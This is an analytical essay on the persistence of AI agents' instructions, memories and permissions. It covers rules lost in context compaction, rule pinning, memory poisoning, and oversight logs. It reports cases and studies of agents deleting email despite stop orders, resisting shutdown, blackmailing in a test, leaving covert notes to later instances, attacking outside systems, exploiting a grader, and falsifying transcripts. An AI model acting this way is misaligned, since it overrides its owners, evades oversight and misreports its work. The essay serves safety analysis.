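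The planted text had this much influence because Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt. Version 2.1.50 stopped doing this, which reduced the text's influence but not how long it lasted. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code deletes session transcripts after a set period but keeps memory files until the user or the agent edits or deletes them.

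An expiry date on memory files alone would not have ended the attack. The attack also changed a settings file that added text to every prompt, and it switched the memory feature back on for users who had turned it off. A time limit would have had to cover those settings too, but few people would want their settings to reset every week.

### Where standing instructions are kept

Memory is only one source of an agent's standing instructions. In Claude Code, how long an instruction lasts depends heavily on where someone put it.

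| Place | How it reaches the model | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Sent with every request | When the developer changes it |
| Main project file | Loaded at the start of each session and reread after compaction | When someone edits the file |
| Rule for particular files | Loaded when the agent opens a matching file | When someone edits the file, though compaction removes it until the agent opens another match |
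| The agent's own memory | First 200 lines loaded at the start of each session | When the user or the agent deletes it |
| Recurring scheduled task | Sent to the model at set times while a session is open | Seven days after creation |
| Conversation | Stays in the context window until compaction | Possibly at the next summary |

Only the scheduled tasks have an expiry date that a designer chose. Anthropic explains that the seven-day limit "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". A user who wants a task to last longer has to cancel and recreate it, or use a separate scheduler meant for lasting jobs. Anthropic also warns that compaction summarizes away the rules for particular files with the rest of the conversation, though a user who has saved such a rule in a file might expect it to be permanent.

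The instruction files are also only advice to the model. Anthropic calls them "context, not enforced configuration" and tells users who need to block an action outright to use the program's settings or a hook. A hook is a small program that runs at a fixed point whatever the model does.

### The order to wait

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete from an inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about the incident. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and by Yue's account the summary left out the order to wait.

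The agent began deleting emails. Yue sent four messages from a phone between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept deleting emails until Yue ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

The compaction explanation comes from Yue, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) notes. When Yue later asked whether the agent remembered the order, it replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because Yue's question had just repeated the order, and a model may say it remembers something it has only just read. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the new messages telling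 it to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, staged a similar situation with 460 emails and an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They told the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until instructed. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarized it, and a scripted user wrote "Keep going" or something similar. The researchers made 20 summaries and continued the conversation from each one five times. The agent deleted nothing before the summary, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

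Only five of the 20 summaries still contained the order. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the order was missing (37 percent) and in two of the 25 where it was present (8 percent). Repeating the order in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Losing the order was therefore a major cause of the deletions, but some happened even when the order was present. In one of these sessions, the agent asked for confirmation and deleted emails in the same step.

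### What a summary does to a rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the same effect with seven models and nine tasks. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some ordinary work, the agent received a request that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action. Each model did every task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 sessions.

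| Condition | Sessions in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Full conversation, including the rule | 0% |
| Conversation summarized | 30% |
| No rule given | 47% |

One summary therefore undid well over half of the rule's effect. The results varied widely by model. After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19 percent and GLM-5.1 in none. DeepSeek did worse after a summary than with no rule, when its rate was 37 percent. Chen attributes this to summaries that present the pending task as normal while leaving out the rule. But with 27 sessions per condition, the difference could be due to chance.

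Whether the agents broke a rule depended mainly on whether it had survived the summary. In a comparison covering five of the models, they never broke a rule that had survived, and broke 38 percent of those that had not. GLM-5.1 did well because of the summaries it wrote. When Chen gave it summaries written by DeepSeek, it broke the rule 53 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent with its own. An owner who chooses a careful model as the agent but lets a different one write the summaries may lose most of the benefit.

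Compaction did not raise the violation rate when the rule was in the system message, which the harness keeps intact. It raised the rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool's output.

Violations rose by 50 points for company rules such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email, compared with 6 points for general safety norms such as not revealing a customer's personal data. Training already makes models reluctant to break those norms, so models depend less on a reminder to follow them. Training does not make a model reluctant to email a contract to a lawyer, so the office assistant depends more on a reminder of its rule about contracts.

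Chen chose to use short summaries. Agents broke the rule in 28 percent of sessions when summaries were limited to 15 words, but in only 7 percent when the limit was 300, so a harness that writes long summaries should do better than the headline figure. But long jobs go through compaction repeatedly, and in Chen's test four rounds raised violations from zero to 78 percent. The problem also appeared in existing agent software. With DeepSeek as the model, violations after compaction reached 65 percent in LangGraph and 100 percent in AutoGen, which simply dropped the oldest messages.

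An agent that loses a rule does not always break it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, replayed recorded agent sessions under increasing pressure on the context window. Rules in protected positions survived, while rules in the ordinary history disappeared, came back weaker or survived only because the system exceeded its limit. Yet in a separate test of behaviour, none of 90 trials produced an unsafe action. Much of the difference from Chen's results may be because Chen's final requests called directly for the forbidden action.

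### Which instructions disappear first

Summaries lose some instructions more than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to recreate an existing program under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on or wrapping the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so a lost rule is unlikely to return.

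On average, Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 of the three rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't be why they started.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81 percent of them. They lost 35.9 percent of the instructions about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone, about six times the 6.2 percent loss rate for instructions about what to build.

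This is probably because an agent can recover what it is building by rereading its own files, while a restriction often exists only in the conversation. A summary is also meant mainly to let the agent continue working, which it can do without knowing its restrictions. The office assistant's summary would probably include "draft a reply to the supplier" but might omit "but don't send it".

Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses, with summaries keeping an average of 17 percent of the instructions tested. They inserted single instructions into about 100,000 tokens of other, often unrelated material and mostly used small open models to write the summaries. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7 and 98 percent, depending on the conversation and the wording of the summary prompt. Summaries were more likely to keep an instruction if the user called it important or gave it late in the conversation, but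 they did not keep it reliably in either case.

Agents can also start breaking prohibitions that are still in their context window. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules at the start of a long debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73 percent of the time at turn 5 and 33 percent at turn 16. It included a required incident number every time, so an owner who checked only for the number would have missed the violations. Two other models showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B hardly broke any rules. Gamage did not test whether a ban on something like revealing passwords would fade as quickly.

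### Pinning a rule

Chen's remedy is pinning, in which the harness keeps a separate copy of the rules, restores them word for word after every compaction, and checks that they are still there. Pinning brought violations back to zero for all seven models. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, or 0.03 percent of the 150,000-token threshold at which compaction starts by default on Anthropic's platform.

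Pinning did not make the agents refuse legitimate work. They completed 99 percent of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90 percent when the rule was just part of the full conversation. Outsiders can deliberately make an agent lose a rule through material it reads, and pinning also prevented the basic versions of that attack from working.

Pinning the rules worked less well against a forged operator message announcing that a new policy replaced them. Violations rose to 17 percent, and labelling the rules as ones that no conversation could override lowered this only to 10 percent. The model receives the real rule and the forged update as text in the same window and can't reliably distinguish which has authority. Chen concludes that operators need a separate channel for changing rules. Even then, a model might follow a forged update, so an important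 rule also needs enforcement outside the model.

Pinning also requires a rule stated in words. If an owner has rejected every draft that mentions prices but has never said why, the harness has no text to pin.

Someone or something must first pick out the rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads each user message and adds any lasting instruction to a register, which the harness attaches to every summary. The register kept more than 90 percent of the instructions, and the main model then complied in 93 to 96 percent of tests. This was a large improvement, but about one in eight action constraints never reached the register.

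Santos-Grueiro recommends that the agent stop if the rules no longer fit. The harness would check before each step that there is room for every rule that applies, and halt the agent rather than let it continue with a shortened set. Gamage's results suggest also restating prohibitions during long stretches between compactions, since a pinned rule gets further from the latest message as the conversation grows.

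### Why grants should lapse and restrictions persist

The case for different defaults rests on what happens when each kind of instruction ends at the wrong time.

| | Ends too soon | Lasts too long |
|---|---|---|
| Grant: access to the mailbox | The assistant asks for access again | A thief or a hijacked assistant can keep reading mail |
| Restriction: no contracts outside the company | The assistant sends a contract out without asking | The assistant refuses a legitimate request, and the owner changes the rule |

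When a grant ends too soon or a restriction lasts too long, the owner usually finds out and can fix it. The opposite mistakes may go unnoticed until they cause damage. Grants should therefore lapse unless someone renews them, and restrictions should persist until someone with the authority to do so removes them. If the rule about contracts needed renewing every week and the owner missed one renewal in 50, the rule would lapse about once a year, with no warning.

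Removing a restriction widens what an agent may do, so it should need the same approval as granting a permission. Compaction can remove a restriction without anyone's approval.

The most dependable way to restrict an agent is often to never give it the permission. Wang and colleagues' agent could delete emails at any time, and its only restriction was an instruction to wait. If the mail server had blocked deletions until the owner approved a list, losing that instruction would have done no harm. This doesn't work for every rule. A mail server can block outside addresses, but recognising a contract in an attachment is harder, so the assistant may still need the written rule.

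Claude Code's defaults only partly follow this principle. Recurring tasks, which let the agent act without a new request, expire after a week, and rules in the main project file persist. But memories also persist, whether they expand or restrict what the agent does, and a restriction given in conversation may disappear while the agent's permissions stay the same. Many other instructions, such as a preference for metric units, hardly affect safety, so owners can keep or drop them as they like.

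### Temporary bans and outdated rules

Suppose the owner tells the assistant on Monday not to email a supplier until Friday, because a lawyer is negotiating with them. This restriction should expire on Friday, which is consistent with the principle because the owner approved its removal in advance by naming the day. The harness should store the date with the rule, because a summary could keep the ban but omit "until Friday", or omit both.

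Wang and colleagues define a constraint as lasting until someone revises or revokes it or its scope ends. But their register, as described, only adds entries. A month later, it would still contain the instruction not to email the supplier, so a working version needs a way to remove expired instructions.

An end date is also risky if the negotiation might overrun. The owner could instead end the ban when a settlement is confirmed, but the confirmation has to come from the lawyer or the owner. In one session of the inbox experiment, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email.

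An outdated restriction is harder to deal with when work is urgent. Suppose a court deadline requires the firm to send a contract to an outside lawyer by 17:00, but a rule from before the firm had a lawyer prohibits it. The owner can approve a narrow exception that allows this contract to be sent once, to this address, before 17:00. The exception expires like any other grant of permission, while the general rule still applies to every other contract. The owner can decide later whether to rewrite the rule.

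If nobody can be reached, the assistant misses the deadline. The principle assumes that doing nothing is usually the safer mistake, but a rule against shutting down a server could let an attack on that server continue. Owners of such systems need to name a deputy or write the emergency exception in advance, so that the agent doesn't have to decide during an emergency which of its rules are out of date.

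Keeping old restrictions can also gradually weaken current ones. Anthropic warns that Claude follows instruction files less reliably when they exceed about 200 lines, and that it may arbitrarily follow one of two conflicting rules. A review date for each restriction would help, provided the restriction stays in force if its owner doesn't respond. Claude Code can already check its instruction files for outdated or conflicting content. It suggests changes but makes them only when the user asks, which suits restrictions better than automatic deletion.

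### Mixed and planted instructions

The instruction "Pay this supplier's invoices without asking me, up to $500" contains a permission and a limit. If a summary kept the permission but dropped the limit, the assistant could pay an invoice of any size. It is safest to make the limit part of the permission, as a capability token does, so that neither can exist without the other. The two then expire together, which does no harm because the assistant goes back to asking about every invoice.

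An instruction's wording is a poor guide to whether it is a restriction or a grant. One of Wang and colleagues' test instructions tells the agent not to ask for confirmation before running commands or making changes. It is phrased as a prohibition, but it removes a check and so widens what the agent may do. A harness that pinned every sentence beginning with "don't" would make this permission permanent. A better test is whether the agent could do more with the instruction than without it. If so, the instruction is a grant and should expire.

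The same test exposes some instructions planted by attackers. For example, an attacker might add a rule that forbids the assistant to phone a supplier about a change of bank details. That rule removes the check that would catch a false account number, so it should expire like a grant of permission, even though it is worded as a restriction.

Other planted rules do restrict the agent. A competitor might plant a ban on ordering from a particular supplier, and a harness that kept all restrictions would keep that one forever. How long a rule lasts therefore has to depend on who made it as well as what it does. The owner's restrictions should last, while restrictions that arrive in a document or a software package should expire soon unless the owner confirms them.

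MemoryTrap shows how difficult it can be to identify a rule's origin. The planted text was in files that Claude Code treated as the user's own, and Cisco warns that such text can present insecure practices as mandatory project requirements. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine, including any script running under that user's account. A harness that judged a rule's origin by its file would have kept the attacker's rules permanently.

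Restrictions meant to last need to be stored where neither the agent nor the software it installs can change them. Claude Code lets an administrator install an instruction file for a whole organisation, and individual developers can't exclude it. But a session started with instruction files turned off skips it, so Anthropic recommends managed settings for rules that a company needs to enforce.

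## When the agent itself is the problem

A misaligned agent regains access after a time limit runs out because its owner starts it and gives it access for every task, whereas a thief would have to break in again. How much expiry and forgetting help against such an agent depends on where its unwanted aim comes from and how long the agent needs to act on that aim.

### Where the aim comes from

Resetting an agent's memory does not remove an aim that comes from the model's weights. If training has left the office assistant with a tendency to hide its mistakes, wiping its notes each night would only erase its record of the mistakes it has hidden.

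An incident at OpenAI came close to testing this. In May 2026, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another in an internal software store, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company rebuilt the store in July for security reasons, which also cleared the messages. On 8 July, the day the rebuilt store came into use, agents in newly started tests set up another message board. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication had become more common over the course of training. The habit was therefore probably in the weights, where clearing the store could not remove it.

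An aim can also develop during a session. After hours of failing to reconcile an account, the assistant might start treating a balanced total as the goal and invent an entry to get one. A reset would remove that history, so it should also clear the aim, unless the assistant has written the aim into its notes.

Some plans need several sessions, whatever their origin. If the assistant has mailbox access on one day and payment access on another, it must carry a plan that uses both from one day to the other. Suppose it writes one note, and a chance to act on the note comes at random, once every 30 days on average. Without a time limit, that chance will eventually come. With a seven-day limit, the probability that it comes before the note expires is 1 − e^(−7/30), or about 21 percent. But an assistant with the aim in its weights could write the note again every day, and the limit would achieve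 nothing.

### DeChant's argument

DeChant (2025) argues in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* that memory can make an agent more dangerous even if no outsider tampers with it. Episodic memory is memory of particular events the agent took part in, such as the owner rejecting Tuesday's draft, rather than of facts such as a supplier's account number. DeChant expects developers to add such memory because it helps agents plan and solve problems, and describes several ways it could go wrong.

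One risk is deception. An agent can deny something without remembering anything, but to keep up a false story for weeks, it has to keep track of what it did and what it told people. DeChant cites a simulation in which GPT-4, under pressure to do something illegal, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This is weak evidence about memory between sessions because the scratchpad held notes only for the task in progress.

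Another is situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. An agent that remembers past tasks could learn when safety audits happen or what they contain, then behave well during them and differently at other times.

Memory also makes agents harder to predict, since nobody knows before deployment what an agent will experience or how it will use those experiences later. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. When the robot is later asked to bake cookies, it goes to the neighbour's apartment by itself because it didn't notice that the owner had asked permission first.

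The same memories could make agents safer. People can't watch everything an agent does, and a good record would show them what it did and help explain why. DeChant adds that an agent's own history is unusually easy to withhold, which is the point that most favours forgetting. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, but its past tasks aren't on the internet, so whoever controls the memory store decides whether the agent can know about them.

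DeChant proposes four principles for agents' memories. People should be able to interpret the memories. Users should be able to add and delete them. Memories should be stored in a format that lets users detach them from the rest of the system. Agents should not be able to edit their own memories.

### How the argument has held up

The point about unpredictability has the best support so far. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), five models did coding chores and wrote notes for later sessions. Between 69 and 94 percent of the notes turned a one-time request into a standing rule. When a user asked an agent to prioritise speed "here", only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that task. The notes came only from coding, but they led to as many additional unsafe actions in everyday tasks as in coding tasks. On tasks where the agent should have asked for confirmation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about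 80 percent of the time with a note about permission and 51 to 57 percent with a note about speed.

Nobody attacked these agents, and they had no hidden aims. They misread ordinary requests as grants, and an expiry date would limit the damage.

The evidence on situational awareness is mixed. The AI evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the message board. Much of the discussion was about how the test would score them, which supports DeChant's concern that memory helps agents learn about their tests. But the agents' main belief, that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, was wrong, because OpenAI's version did no such check.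 Shared memory spread this mistake too, and agents that already had a passing answer kept attacking.

A model doesn't need memory to suspect that it is being tested. When Anthropic examined 414 transcripts of simulated scenarios with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, a classifier found five in which the model appeared to recognise its situation. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to do so in 18.

DeChant's claim about long deceptions remains largely untested. Anthropic's 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's abilities and safety tests) covering Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception. This is somewhat reassuring, but monitoring would be most likely to miss a deception that succeeded.

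The four principles have had mixed success. Most agents' memories are text, which people can read and delete, but reading them may not reveal a problem. In *The Memory Trap*, ratings of how broadly a note applied did not consistently predict whether it would lead to unsafe actions. Products have also moved away from the rule against self-editing. Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude create, update and delete files in its own memory directory. DeChant accepts that an agent's memories have to be formed somehow, but wants the agent to leave them alone afterwards. That would stop an agent from rewriting its history, but not from recording a harmful plan.

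### Notes for a later instance

Models have written such plans in tests. Apollo Research, which Anthropic hired to test an early version of Claude Opus 4, found the model leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought the attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic said that this early version was far too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that most of the test prompts told it to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic did not repeat those tests on the final model, but judged from similar ones that it behaved roughly like other released models.

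The final model did have a related weakness. It rarely started an attempt to copy itself out of Anthropic's control, but it generally continued one when a fictional record indicated that an earlier instance had started it. Anthropic attributes this to excessive deference, with the model treating its past self much like a user. An old note can therefore lead a model to do something it would not have started on its own.

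Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested the whole sequence with 11 models and 20 scenarios. The first agent received a prompt that gave it a misaligned goal. It lacked the permission or opportunity to act on that goal, but it could append notes to its memory. A second agent, which was able to act, then started with those notes, a neutral prompt and an unrelated task. In one scenario, the first agent wrongly regarded a folder as a security risk, and the second deleted it, destroying the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

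When the first agent's prompt stated the goal outright, the goal reached the second agent and led to the action in 58 percent of runs. This happened in 18 percent of runs when the prompt described only the agent's values, and never without a misaligned prompt. The figures below cover a slightly different set of 156 combinations of model and scenario, with the goal stated outright.

| Defence | Runs in which the second agent carried out the goal |
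|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Another model checked each note before storage | 34% |
| No memory tool, but files persisted | 11% |

The checking model did worst with notes that looked like ordinary policies or lessons from experience. Removing the memory tool worked better, mainly because the second agent often failed to find what the first had written. Even without the tool, the first agent recorded its goal in a file in 74 percent of sessions. A time limit that applied only to memories would leave those files in place.

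Das and colleagues searched for prompts that produced the behaviour, and the more explicit ones sometimes hinted that the goal had to carry over to later sessions. The rates therefore do not measure how often a model would develop such goals. The results are better evidence that an agent without a bad aim will often act on notes written by an agent that has one.

Age alone did little to reduce the notes' effect. In eight further tests, up to 100 unrelated sessions added other notes to the memory before the final agent ran. In five tests, the final agent carried out the goal about as often as it would have with a freshly planted note. In two, an intervening agent recognised the note as suspicious, and in only one did the note seem to become less effective because it was buried among the others. An expiry date would have removed the note in all eight tests, provided no agent had copied it.

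Notes can also spread among agents working at the same time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems and shared a library of knowledge. After they had solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the method for exploiting it had spread through the library and the agents had used it to get the remaining 34 marked as solved. A one-hour limit on library entries would have been too long to prevent this.

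Researchers disagree about how serious this kind of spread is. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that long-term goals tend to spread because an agent that has one benefits from recruiting others, but it considers this quite unlikely to produce consistently hostile behaviour in current AIs. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* points out that tests at the end of training may miss an aim that appears only after months of use. By contrast, Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a 2026 study that found the risks of spread between agents easy to reduce for now.

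A note to a later instance can have a legitimate purpose. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, when used in the company's coding tool Codex, keeps notes across context windows so that it loses fewer details to compaction. Reports can also be ambiguous about who a note was for. Reuters reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on escaping the company's internal constraints. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* asked whether this meant the same agent later in its task or other agents. If memory expired at the end of each task, notes stored there would not reach other agents, but an agent could still leave notes for itself within the task.

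### Long sessions

Limits on session length predate most agents. In February 2023 Microsoft restricted its new Bing chatbot to five turns per conversation, after finding that very long conversations could confuse the model. In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could weaken as a conversation grew. Both statements concerned chatbots, and neither company said how often these problems occurred.

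Later studies measured the effect in agents. *Technical Report* (2025) tested for goal drift, a gradual departure from an agent's original goal, over more than 100,000 tokens. Every agent tested showed some tendency to drift when it faced competing goals. The study linked this to a growing tendency to continue the pattern of earlier text.

Newer models resist drift better, but they can inherit it. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents ran a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation with instructions to maximise profit. Recent models largely kept to that goal under pressure. But when they took over a conversation in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. Switching to a better model halfway through may therefore not be enough, and ending a session helps only if the next one doesn't load the old conversation.

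The Hugging Face incident also suggests that behaviour can worsen as an agent keeps working, but it doesn't isolate the effect of time. OpenAI found that some agents tried riskier strategies as they used more reasoning effort, but most were also stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that spent just as long on an easy task might have caused no trouble.

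A daily reset would be an easy precaution against drift in the office assistant, as long as the harness reloads the owner's rules from a protected copy. The assistant's own summary of the day could carry the drift into the next session.

### How agents respond to shutdown

A time limit takes away an agent's memory, permissions or standing instructions, so it matters how agents react to such losses or to being switched off. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and continued 88 to 95 percent of the time.

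Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. Telling the models to comply reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Giving the shutdown instruction priority over every other instruction lowered Grok 4's rate to 2 percent. In a separate test by Google DeepMind researchers, three models stopped resisting entirely once they were told exactly how to comply.

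Schlatter and colleagues take their results as a sign that resistance to shutdown may be hard to eliminate in some systems. Thorstad replies that they studied only one task, that no serious harm was at stake, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. On Thorstad's reading, the models may simply have been trying to finish their assigned task. This fits the DeepMind result better, though a model that ignores a shutdown to finish its work is still a problem for its owner.

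Blackmail is harder to explain as confusion. In a test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 fictional emails indicating that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values. But Anthropic had told the model to consider the long-term consequences for its goals, and had designed the scenario so that it could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, the model strongly preferred to plead with decision-makers.

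Neither test involved the routine expiry of a memory or permission. Expiry also depends less on the agent's cooperation. Agents in the maths test could prevent the shutdown, but the office's mail server rejects an expired credential whatever the assistant does. The assistant could still look for another way in, as Claude Code did when it hit a login error. Its instructions should therefore explain that access will end, that stopping is acceptable, and how to ask for more access.

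### When a deadline backfires

An agent that knows when its access will end has a reason to act before then. The effect on the owner's risk depends on whether the owner notices failed attempts. Suppose a misaligned agent with permanent access would wait a month for a good opportunity and then succeed 60 percent of the time, while weekly expiry makes it act early, with a 20 percent chance of success. If the owner notices the first failure and shuts the agent down, the deadline cuts the risk by two thirds. If nobody notices and the agent's access is renewed each week, it has a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, so the deadline barely reduces the risk.

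Milder effects of approaching limits have already appeared. *The model that learned to worry*, by fischerafael, recounts that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts and finished tasks too early when it seemed to be running out of context window. The model consistently underestimated how much space it had left. Fortune (2025) reports that it also wrote more notes for itself as it neared the limit. These were ordinary work notes, but the model's behavior shows that an expected limit can change when an agent stores information and how carefully it works.

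The Hugging Face incident had more worrying examples. One agent paused because it doubted that an attack was permitted, but continued after another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. The go-ahead may have mattered more than the deadline, because the agent treated it as authorisation. METR also found agents recruiting others that had little of their task budget left, and so perhaps less to lose, and persuading them to take part in experiments that could ruin the recruits' chances of passing.

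Agents also stored information elsewhere. According to OpenAI, the unauthorised communication often began when one agent left a file in an outside system as extra memory and others found it. The agents in the experiment by Das and colleagues used files when they had no memory tool. An approaching expiry date did not cause the behaviour in either case. None of these studies compared misaligned agents under short and long limits, so the more serious backfire, in which a deadline prompts a harmful act that would not otherwise have happened, is possible but has not been observed.

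Owners can reduce the incentive without giving up expiry. The harness can hold the credential so that the model never sees its exact end date, and it can save unfinished work where the owner can inspect it. However, hiding the date also prevents an honest agent from planning its work around it.

### Records that outlast the agent's memory

If the agent forgets and nobody else has a record, an owner who later suspects misconduct has nothing to examine. The first known message in the OpenAI incident dates from 12 May, and the security alert that led to the full investigation came 68 days later, on 19 July. If the logs had lasted only 30 days, investigators could have looked back no further than 19 June. Overseers therefore have to keep their records for longer than detection is likely to take, even if the agent's own memory is short.

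The overseer's log and the agent's working notes also need separate storage. METR notes that when one agent's virtual computer was reset, the agent lost its recent memory and the investigators lost the matching part of its transcript, though the messages it had posted survived. At least 20 percent of the agents METR studied showed interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small tests. A record can't be trusted if it passes through software that the agent controls. DeChant's rule against self-editing therefore matters more for the overseer's log than for the agent's working notes.

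A lasting log conflicts with the duty to delete personal data. The office assistant's log would include customers' addresses, complaints and perhaps medical details. DeChant warns that families, companies and governments could all use agents' memories to spy on people, and a complete log would be just as useful to them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose, and people can ask it to delete their data. Exceptions include cases where another law requires the organisation to keep the data.

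The EU's AI Act has such a requirement for high-risk systems, like those that screen job applicants. Providers and users must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most such uses. An assistant that only sorts mail and pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so general privacy rules would require its owner to justify how long any log is kept.

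One compromise is to keep different parts of the log for different lengths of time. The firm could store the time, tool and recipient of every action for a year but delete the text of messages after 90 days, and let only an investigator open either. In August, the log would still show that the assistant had sent a contract to an outside address in March, but it might no longer show why. That could hinder an investigation, since METR needed the agents' full reasoning to work out what they had been trying to do.
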